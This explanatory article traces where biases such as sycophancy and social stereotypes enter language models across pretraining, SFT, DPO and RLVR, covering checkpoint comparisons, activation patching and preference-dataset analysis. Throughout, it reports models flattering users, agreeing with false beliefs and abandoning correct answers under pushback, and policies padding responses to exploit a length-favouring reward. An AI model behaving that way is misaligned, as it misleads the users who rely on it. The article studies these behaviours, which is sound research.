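# Tracing where bias enters a language model during preference training

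## How preference training works and what tracing a bias means

Preference training is the part of building an AI assistant in which developers adjust a language model toward responses people prefer. They show a rater two responses to the same request, record which the rater picks, and train the model to produce more responses like those picked. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) follows the method from agents that played Atari games in 2017, through the first language models trained with it in 2019, to ChatGPT, which made it famous.

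Preference training can also produce habits that nobody wanted. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that it applauded a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines as affirming a user's stated or implied stance even when that stance conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. Another unwanted habit is padding answers.

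Tracing a bias means finding out which part of training it came from, so that a team can choose the right fix. A team that blames its raters will rewrite their instructions and pay for new labels. This is expensive and may help little if the bias came from the model's earlier training or from how strongly preference training optimized the model.

### One preference pair, step by step

Suppose a user is preparing a school talk on why the Great Wall of China is the only human structure visible from the Moon, and asks for an opening line. One response praises the topic and offers a stirring line about astronauts gazing down at the wall. The other explains that nobody can see the wall from the Moon with the naked eye, and offers an opening line about the myth instead. This pair is invented, but real datasets contain many like it.

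**Pretraining.** A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The result is the base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then produces stray dates and scraps of web text. Given the Great Wall message, a base model might continue writing as the user, or produce a forum thread in which one person agrees and another objects. The web contains both the myth and its debunking, so the base model can already produce either response.

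**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers next collect example requests with good responses and train the model on them. The model still learns to predict the next token, but usually only the response's tokens count toward the training loss. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. After this stage, the model answers the user. Suppose it gives the flattering response one time in five and the correcting response the other four.

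**Sampling pairs.** In the standard recipe, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the SFT model. Many teams use other models instead. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the makers of OLMo 3, another open model, built their pairs. For 125,000 pairs, they took the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth the size, assuming that the larger model writes better. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing models from a pool of 23.

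**Labelling.** A person or an AI judge marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Some interfaces also let the judge rate the strength of the preference on a scale of up to eight points, though developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. Suppose our rater vaguely remembers hearing that the wall is visible from the Moon, and picks the flattering response. The finished record contains the prompt, both responses and the label, but not the rater's reason. Tracing is hard largely because that reason is missing.

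**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and response. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. The loss, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

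loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model starts out scoring the correcting response at 1.2 and the flattering one at 0.2, it gives the rater's actual choice, the flattering response, a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training on this pair and others like it moves the scores, and once they have swapped, the loss is 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A reward is therefore informative only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

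**Optimising the policy.** The language model in training is the policy, written π, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers now adjust it to maximise

E[r] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, normally the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two agree exactly. A larger β gives the penalty less weight, so training pushes harder toward reward. Shapira and colleagues write the objective this way, but Lambert and many others use β for the inverse, so in their formulas a larger β gives the penalty more weight.

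The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(response) = π_ref(response) · e^(β·r(response)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1 and the flattering response one point ahead, its odds against the correcting response rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. If those are the only two responses the model ever gives, flattery goes from 20 percent of answers to about 40, which is how optimisation amplifies a gap in reward. Real training runs only approximate this solution, using reinforcement learning algorithms that sample responses, score them and nudge the model's parameters.

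### Training without a separate reward model

Much of the open research on tracing uses a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can solve the last equation for the reward:

r(response) = (1/β)·log(π(response)/π_ref(response)) + (1/β)·log Z

The term with Z depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels. The remaining quantity, (1/β)·log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable training has made a response than it was under the reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the pairs.

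At the start the policy equals the reference, so both of our responses have an implicit reward of zero. Each update then pushes the probability of the flattering response up and that of the correcting one down, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both responses often falls, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability may shift to responses that appear nowhere in the data, so a habit that shows up after DPO may not appear in any chosen response.

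RLHF produces a reward model that an investigator can test by itself, before any policy has trained against it. DPO fits the reward and the policy in one step, which leaves only the policy to examine. DPO also normally trains on a fixed set of responses, while some other methods keep sampling new ones from the model as it changes. A survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, calls the first approach offline and the second online.

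Current pipelines have more stages than this, so there are more places to look for the source of a bias. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 follow DPO with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematics answer is correct. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, has eight stages and puts RLHF last, to shape qualities that no program can check. Leading companies run many rounds and do not publish the details.

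### Three things called bias

"Bias" can mean systematic error by raters, a reward that tracks the wrong property, or social stereotypes. These meanings are easy to confuse because one dataset can have all three problems.

Rater error is the most familiar source of bias. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe labellers who prefer longer responses regardless of quality, and others who favour agreement or flattery even when it is inaccurate. These errors matter because they lean one way. A careless rater who sometimes picks at random shrinks the learned differences in reward but mostly leaves their order alone, whereas a rater who always forgives flattery can reverse it. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats human labels as noisy but not very biased, and labels from AI judges as consistent but more biased. For instance, AI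 judges tend to rate their own writing higher.

A reward model can also go wrong when the raters have made no mistakes. Suppose raters always pick the more informative response, and informative responses tend to be longer. A reward model can fit their choices quite well by scoring length, and a policy trained against it may then learn to pad its responses. The rater may have chosen our flattering response because they shared the user's mistake, or because its opening line was better written. The reward model could learn from that choice to favour agreement, praise or vivid prose.

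Social stereotypes are biases in the model's output about groups of people, such as steering women toward lower-paid careers. The term describes the content of the harm, whatever its source. A stereotype could come from the pretraining text, from raters who share it, or from a reward that depends on some property correlated with it.

### Where a bias can enter

The base model is the earliest possible source of bias. In the exact solution above, optimisation multiplies the probabilities that the reference policy already assigns, so a response with probability zero stays at zero. Flattery that becomes conspicuous after RLHF must therefore have had some probability before it. It may have been common in the base model, or rare there and made more likely by SFT examples.

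Bias can enter next through the choice of prompts and candidate responses, which is easy to overlook because no one has judged anything yet. If no prompt contains a mistaken belief, the reward model must extrapolate from other prompts to the Great Wall case. If both candidates flatter the user, even an ideal rater cannot reward a correction. If the chosen response always comes from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, as in part of the OLMo 3 data, training rewards every habit more common in the large model, including those unrelated to quality.

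The errors just described can enter through the labels, depending in part on how the labeling job is set up. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. A rater who believed the Great Wall message when they wrote it would be a poor judge of whether it needed correcting.

Fitting the reward model can then introduce a bias that the labels neither support nor rule out. Many scoring rules give the same results on a finite set of comparisons but different results elsewhere. If the flattering responses in the data were also the longer ones, the labels fit a reward for flattery and a reward for length equally well, and details of the fitting determine which one the reward model learns.

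Optimisation is the last point where bias can enter. A policy trained to raise its reward can drift toward responses unlike any the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores for such responses are unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the KL penalty.

These places also interact. Shapira and colleagues observe that earlier work often did not establish whether sycophancy grew because of the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or both. In the simple case above, a reward that favours flattery has almost no effect when β is near zero, and a large β does not increase flattery when the reward favours correction. The increase needs both a reward that favours flattery and a large enough β, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it comes from each.

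### What an explanation can claim

The weakest claim about a bias is that it exists. For example, a model might agree with mistaken users on 30 of 100 prompts. This result measures the model's behaviour but doesn't identify the cause.

A stronger claim associates the bias with a place in the pipeline. For example, the model may flatter users more after DPO than before it, or the chosen responses in a dataset may agree with users more often than the rejected ones do. Such findings narrow the search, but they can mislead. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that each training stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved model) that the previous stage produced, so researchers cannot separate a stage's effects from what it inherited by studying a single sequence. The study therefore compares five sequences, with some stages omitted or reordered.

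The third claim, and the only causal one, is that changing the part of training to which the bias was traced changes the bias. For example, the model would flatter less if it were retrained without the pairs in which the flattering response was preferred, with everything else kept the same.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw a similar distinction for research on models' internals, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. In their example, if a model's internal state predicts whether it will refuse a request, that is an association. If replacing the internal state changes how often the model refuses, that is the effect of an intervention, under the conditions tested. The third rung of the ladder, the counterfactual, is about whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if its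 internal state had been different. For training data, the equivalent question is whether a particular user would have received a correction if one rater had chosen differently. Knowing the average effect over many prompts is not enough to answer that question.

Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They attributed this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to bad results, but a claim like "the model encodes flattery here" still deserves a careful reading.

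An experiment can show that a change in training reduces a bias without showing where the bias came from. For example, if developers lowered the reward each time the model agreed with a false belief, flattery would probably fall even if it came from pretraining. Removing the suspected cause, such as a set of preference pairs, is more informative than adding a penalty. If flattery falls but doesn't disappear after those pairs are removed, they contributed to it, and so did something else.

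### Looking inside a model

Some tracing methods compare datasets or outputs, while others examine the computation that turns a prompt into a response. On their own, methods of the second kind locate a bias within a finished model. Connecting that location to a training stage or a set of preference pairs requires further evidence, usually from training.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. Each layer of a language model computes new activations from earlier ones. If the model responds differently to a user who asserts that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon than to one who asks whether it is, the activations must differ somewhere. The individual numbers are usually hard to interpret, so the tools described next are needed to analyze them.

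A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that reads a property off a model's activations. A researcher builds one by collecting activations from messages with and without a mistaken belief, then fitting weights that separate the two groups. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but as Joshi and colleagues stress, the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find structure without labels, whereas a probe needs them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) also draws this contrast. An SAE is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding the activation and the total size of the weights on the directions. The second penalty drives most of the weights to zero. Several different dictionaries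 can do about equally well by this standard, so a low error does not guarantee that the directions match the model's own concepts.

Here, a feature is one direction in such a dictionary. Researchers usually name it after the texts that activate it most strongly, so a direction that responds to compliments might be labeled "praise for the user". The label is a guess about when the feature is active, not about whether it affects the response. Some authors use the word more broadly; Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of a model's representation a feature, whether or not it is meaningful.

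Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. A common method subtracts the average activation on responses that correct the user from the average on responses that flatter them, then adds a multiple of the difference to a layer's activations. If larger multiples produce more flattery, the direction gives some control over the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents steering as one of the most direct tests of whether a feature causally influences behaviour or merely correlates with it. However, the vector may mix flattery with other traits, such as politeness, and controlling flattery this way doesn't prove that the model ordinarily produces it this way.

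Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a clean and a corrupted input differ in one controlled respect. Here the clean message asserts the myth and the corrupted one asks neutrally whether it is true. The researcher runs the model on the neutral message, swaps in one layer's activations from the other run, and checks whether the flattering response returns. Repeating this layer by layer shows where the relevant information is. If the response returns, the swap was enough to restore it, but other routes through the network might do the same. Patching in the opposite direction, from the neutral run into the flattering one, tests whether the behaviour depends on that layer, but a second route can take over and hide the dependence.

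## Comparing training checkpoints to find the stage where a bias appears

The easiest way to link a bias to a part of training is to run the same test on the model saved after each stage and see where the score changes. Suppose a team gives 100 messages like the Great Wall one to four checkpoints of a model. The base model agrees with the user's mistake 28 times, the SFT model 30 times, the DPO model 46 times and the final RLVR model 45 times. Given these invented results, the team would check its preference pairs before its web text or SFT examples.

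The comparison needs no new training, but it only shows an association between a training stage and the bias. A jump in bias at the DPO stage doesn't show which preference pairs caused it, how they did so, or whether the same pairs would have affected a different model in the same way.

### Checkpoints and tests that can be compared

The method requires saved checkpoints from every stage, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. Much of the work therefore uses OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the training data and the weights after each stage. To study pretraining alone, researchers often use Pythia, an older family with many saved checkpoints per model.

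Each checkpoint also has to descend from the earlier one it is compared with, and matching names don't guarantee this. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found that the released base version of OLMo 2 1B is not the parent of the released assistant. They compared the models' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The assistant's similarity was zero to the released base model but 0.995 to the last checkpoint of mid-training, a short phase at the end of pretraining that uses a smaller, cleaner mix of text. Anyone who compared the two released models to study post-training would have attributed differences between models with unrelated weights to that stage.

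Finally, the test has to work on a model that can't yet follow instructions. BBQ, a common benchmark for social bias, fails this requirement. For example, it describes a janitor and a scientist talking about their careers, asks which one failed classes in high school, and offers three lettered answers, one of which is that nobody can tell. Early checkpoints often gave no valid answer. OLMo 2 1B and 7B also favoured particular letters, even after post-training. Because BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, a model that always picks A looks unbiased.

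Yahia and colleagues therefore relied on tests that use the model's probabilities directly. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs of sentences such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length, so 50 means no overall preference. StereoSet works similarly. These tests work on any checkpoint, but they measure which sentence has the higher probability, and an assistant may never write either one to a user.

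### Stereotypes settle early in pretraining

The study covers more than 780 checkpoints, including OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. In all of them, the bias scores rose early in pretraining and then mostly levelled off. The CrowS-Pairs results for OLMo 2 1B show the pattern, both overall and for three of the ten categories:

| Checkpoint | Overall | Race | Nationality | Physical appearance |
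|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1 | 52.6 | 38.4 | 43.1 |
| Step 10,000 of pretraining | 54.9 | 55.5 | 46.3 | 59.7 |
| Step 130,000 (about 7% of pretraining) | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.9 | 66.7 |
| End of pretraining | 59.7 | 59.5 | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| End of mid-training | 59.8 | 60.0 | 53.2 | 68.1 |
| SFT | 59.1 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 66.7 |
| DPO | 59.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 70.8 |
| Final model, after RLVR | 59.7 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 70.8 |

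The overall score rises 12 points in the first 7 percent of pretraining and less than 2 points over the rest of training. This small later rise obscures larger changes during post-training, when the race score falls by almost 4 points and the nationality score rises by almost 5. The untrained model in the first row has learned no stereotypes but still scores 38 on nationality, presumably because of how the sentences happen to break into tokens, so the change between checkpoints is more informative than the distance from 50.

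Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model picks up stereotypes as it learns which words go together. To test this, they counted how often the paired words occur within 40 words of each other in a sample of the pretraining text, and compared the counts with what chance would produce. If "Italy" appears near "lazy" more often than chance would predict, and near "diligent" less often, the text leans towards the stereotype. They then checked whether the sentences with the strongest lean in the text also had the strongest lean in the model, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent before training. From step 2,000 onwards it was statistically significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and in OLMo it stayed fairly steady through post-training.

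This fits their explanation, but it is only a correlation. They also report that bias scores rise with language ability, with a correlation between 0.89 and 0.96 for CrowS-Pairs across OLMo 2 1B checkpoints. This is weaker evidence, because any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate.

Changing the pretraining text is a more direct test. The study compares 25 one-billion-parameter models that share an architecture but differ in their data. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores range from 52.0 to 59.8, so the data affect the score. The effects are hard to predict, however. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50 on both benchmarks, but raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other.

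The random seed also affects scores. Ten copies of Pythia 410M, which differ only in the seed that sets their initial weights and the order of their data, ended between 48.8 and 52.8 overall, but between 45.8 and 65.3 on physical appearance. That category has only 72 pairs, so the seed alone can produce a gap of 14 pairs between two models. This doesn't undermine the curve for a single run, because its checkpoints share a seed, but a shift in one small category may not show up in another run.

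### Whether post-training changes the mechanism

Even if a score stays flat, the way the model arrives at it could change. Yahia and colleagues looked for such a change by using activation patching on three pairs of base and assistant models: OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

They took StereoSet sentences that differ in one word, such as a sentence calling Italy a country of lazy or of diligent people. The model's preference is the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped version minus that of the other. The corrupted run here uses the same sentence as the clean one, with random noise added to the representation of "Italy" to weaken the cue for the stereotype. The patched run keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one token and one layer. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) measures how much of the lost preference comes back:

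NIE = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For gender stereotypes in the OLMo 2 1B base model, the clean preference is 0.241, and the noise lowers it to 0.145. Restoring the first layer's activation at the subject raises it to about 0.212, which gives an NIE of 0.70. The assistant's NIE at the same place is 0.69. Across layers, the base and assistant curves are similar in all three families and never differ by more than 0.17.

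The researchers then patched across models, restoring the assistant's corrupted run with activations from its base model, and the reverse. The other model's activations worked about as well as the model's own, but they should have worked less well if post-training had rewritten the representation of the stereotype. At the first layer, the NIE differed from that of ordinary patching by at most 0.024, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero.

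The size of the preferences changed a little more. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14 percent in OLMo 2 and 10 percent in Qwen2.5. In Llama 3.2 it shrank by 9 percent, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

This is decent evidence that post-training left the mechanism mostly alone, but it covers only part of the bias. In the OLMo example, the noise removes 40 percent of the preference. The NIE doesn't measure the other 60 percent, which remains even with the subject scrambled, perhaps because one of the two words is more common in such sentences. Post-training also barely changed the weights of these models (the cosine similarities are 0.987 or higher), so one would expect their early activations to be interchangeable for many purposes. The result would be more informative if compared with the same test on a behaviour that post-training certainly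 changes, such as refusing harmful requests.

### A preference that appears at DPO

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, compared training stages and found a very different result. In each test message, a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks they will request, one harmless and one harmful. The text stops just before the user reports the result, and Nguyen measures the probabilities the model assigns to "heads" and "tails". A neutral predictor would treat the coin as fair. The score is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, averaged over 400 items that vary which task comes first and whether heads or tails selects it.

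The base model of OLMo 3.1 32B scored +0.10, meaning it gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 55 percent. The score stayed about the same after SFT, rose to +0.40 (70 percent) after DPO, and hardly changed after RLVR. Nguyen gave all the checkpoints this version of the test in plain text because base models have no chat format.

Because a coin flip reported by the user is an unusual measure of an assistant's preferences, Nguyen checked it in six other models by asking each one directly which task it preferred. The harmful tasks a model least preferred also tended to bias the reported coin flip most, with a pooled correlation of 0.62.

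OLMo 3 32B Think, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, also went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but its score stayed near the base model's at every stage. DPO therefore doesn't produce the preference by itself. Nguyen suggests that the preference pairs explain the difference. The Instruct model's pairs compare chat responses, whereas Think's compare a strong reasoner's output with a weak one's on reasoning tasks. This is plausible, but the two pipelines also use different SFT data, and the study has no experiment that changes only the preference pairs.

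The jump at DPO is compatible with the flat curve for stereotypes because the two studies measured different biases. Web text often links groups of people with traits, and a model learns those links by predicting the text. Preference pairs rarely set a stereotype against its opposite, so they give DPO little data for correcting those links. Web text has no consistent answer to how an assistant should treat a harmful request, but preference pairs can rank responses to such requests directly. The studies also used different kinds of test and models of different sizes, so neither result shows how DPO affects bias in general.

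In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that the contrast within the pairs is what matters. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked each saved checkpoint 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

SFT changed the model's answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised Llama 3 3B's average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

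Preference training on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, usually did less. On three topics, DPO shifted no stance by more than 0.13. Exceptions included SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, which raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small shifts to the data, in which the chosen and rejected responses express nearly the same values. When they built synthetic pairs with a deliberate gap in values, preference training reshaped the model's answers. A finding that DPO doesn't change values may therefore be specific to UltraFeedback.

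### Social biases that move after pretraining

Tests of what a model writes or decides can give different results from tests of sentence probabilities. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied which gender OLMo 3 infers for people in various occupations. The odds that the model inferred a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. For an occupation where the base model chose a woman half the time, this would mean 70, 73 and 76 percent. Post-training raised the share of women across occupations, but the base model's stereotyped differences between occupations persisted.

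*Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, found that age bias in OLMo 3.1 worsened significantly at SFT and hardly changed at DPO or RLVR. In the same test, the base model had a small positive coefficient for Black applicants, which fell to almost nothing at SFT. Because SFT worsened one bias and nearly removed another in this pipeline, a claim about where "social bias" enters needs to specify the bias and the test.

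### Sycophancy has no single starting point

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the common view among researchers that preference training causes sycophancy. They studied three open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, and concluded that most of the sycophancy was in place by the end of SFT. On every test and model, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92 percent of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

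Their percentages for OLMo 3 7B show how much the history depends on what one measures:

| Behaviour | Base | SFT | DPO | Final, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

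The base model gives up correct answers more often than any later checkpoint. Protecting the user's self-image mostly appears during SFT. Agreement with the user's opinions increases most during RLVR, so comparing SFT with DPO would miss that increase.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that sycophantic agreement in the same model emerges at DPO. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, because all three rows above also rise by 2 to 4 points at DPO, and partly about how to measure the change. Yang and colleagues express the SFT score as a share of the later score, which makes late changes look small whenever the early score is high. In Tülu 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8 to 92.0 percent during DPO. The SFT score was 92 percent of the later score, but the share of cases in which the model did not side with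 the user fell by nearly half, from 15.2 to 8.0 percent.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, identify a deeper problem with such scores. Whether a model changes its answer depends on both how hard the user's suggestion pushes it and how firmly it held the answer. They measure firmness as the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the user's suggested answer. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this difference, and the model switches to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the original difference.

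Suppose a base model favors its original answer over a suggested one by 1 point, and its assistant version does so by 3. If the suggestion pushes both models 2 points toward the suggested answer, the base model switches and the assistant doesn't. Judging by the number of changed answers, post-training would appear to have reduced sycophancy, when it had only made the model more confident. Yao and colleagues therefore compare suggestions on questions where the model favors its original answer by a similar margin.

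One study tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviours with different origins. When the prompt contained a claim about the answer, every base model already shifted its answers toward the claim, and did so more when the source was a professor than when it was unreliable. When the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or suggesting another answer, base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answer more often than its base model, even on questions where both had been equally confident.

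This seems to conflict with the 78.4 percent for the OLMo 3 base model in the table. But the pushback in that test escalates to arguments and citations, so a base model may be following the claims in the text, much as it does when they appear in the prompt. That explanation is a guess until researchers run both tests on the same checkpoints.

### What the stage of appearance leaves open

A training stage can change a model's internal preferences while leaving its output score roughly the same, so comparing outputs alone can miss the change. Nguyen also estimated the coin-flip preference at each layer of OLMo 3.1 32B by converting the layer's activations into next-token probabilities, as though that layer were the last. In the base model, the preference for the harmless outcome rose to +0.31 late in the network, and the final layers then reduced it to +0.10. SFT removed most of that internal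 preference but left the output roughly unchanged. DPO rebuilt it to a peak of about +0.60, and this time most of it remained at the output.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a bias comes from the stage where it first appears. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. One test measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the base versions of OLMo-7B and T5-11B scored close to zero on one form of this bias. After each model's usual instruction tuning, a kind of SFT, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Someone comparing checkpoints would trace both scores to instruction tuning.

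Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether the instruction data determined the direction of the bias. They trained each base model on its own instruction set and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. Most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive, whichever set they were trained on. So although the bias appeared during tuning, the base model largely determined its direction.

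Across 32 biases, too, models that shared a base model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means overlapping groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Grouping by base model fit clearly better, but even those groups were loose. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had tuned.

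This experiment does not prove that tuning hardly matters. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment shows the influence of the whole base model. It also used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights and may have limited how far tuning could move the models. The experiment tested only instruction tuning. A full swap at the preference stage would train each of two SFT models on each of two sets of preference pairs.

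## Describing what a preference dataset rewards

If comparing checkpoints suggests that the bias comes from the preference pairs, the next step is to find out what the pairs reward. Reading them all is rarely practical. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes Community Alignment, a public dataset with more than 233,000 comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pairs can predict the choices but doesn't show the reasons for them. Researchers have therefore built tools that summarize a dataset as a short list of readable preferences before anyone trains a model on it.

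*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. For example, a dataset can measure a preference for flattery only if one response flatters more than the other in some of its pairs. The annotators' choices in those pairs show whether they have that preference.

### From response pairs to features

Movva and colleagues start with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They embed both responses in a pair and subtract one vector from the other. The resulting 1,536 numbers reflect how the responses differ, though no single number has an obvious meaning.

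They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. Its features describe the data, not the inner workings of a model later trained on it. The dictionary has only 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. Larger dictionaries produced more redundant features and didn't predict choices any better. Feature values can be negative, unlike in most sparse autoencoders. If a feature represents flattery, a positive value means the first response flatters more, a negative value means the second does, and zero means flattery doesn't distinguish the two.

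Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and picks the response that better fits it, if either fits. The researchers keep the feature only if these picks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers replaced the SAE with principal component analysis, an older way of finding the main directions in which data vary, only 4.9 passed.

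None of these steps uses the annotators' choices, so a team can run them before paying for labels. The last step relates each feature to the choices with a logistic regression:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in longer responses.

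### Reading a coefficient

Both z and ℓ are scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. Suppose the flattery feature has a weight β of 0.4, and the two responses in a pair are otherwise evenly matched. If the first response's lead in flattery grows by one unit, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to σ(0.4), or about 60 percent. A weight of −0.4 would lower it to about 40 percent.

The same weight changes the probability less when one response is already strongly favored. The weight multiplies the odds by e^0.4, or about 1.5, which would raise a 90 percent chance of being chosen to only 93 percent.

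A standard deviation of an SAE feature is hard to picture, so Movva and colleagues also report how much the predicted win rate changes on average when a response has the feature, with length held constant. They list how often each feature occurs too. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, a lack of substance on Israel and Palestine lowers a response's predicted win rate by 18 points, but the feature appears in only 2 percent of pairs.

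### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared the SAE features with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B to see how much the features miss. They used AUC, which here is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a pair whose first response won than to a pair whose first response lost. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

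The figures behind that average range from 93 percent on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, to 30 percent on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of crowdworkers' choices. A short list of features therefore describes LMArena's votes fairly completely but HH-RLHF's choices poorly. Most of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the SAE is applied, since a predictor with access to the full embeddings scores only 0.647, against the reward model's 0.789. The embeddings cover the responses without the prompt, so they may miss whether a response suits the request.

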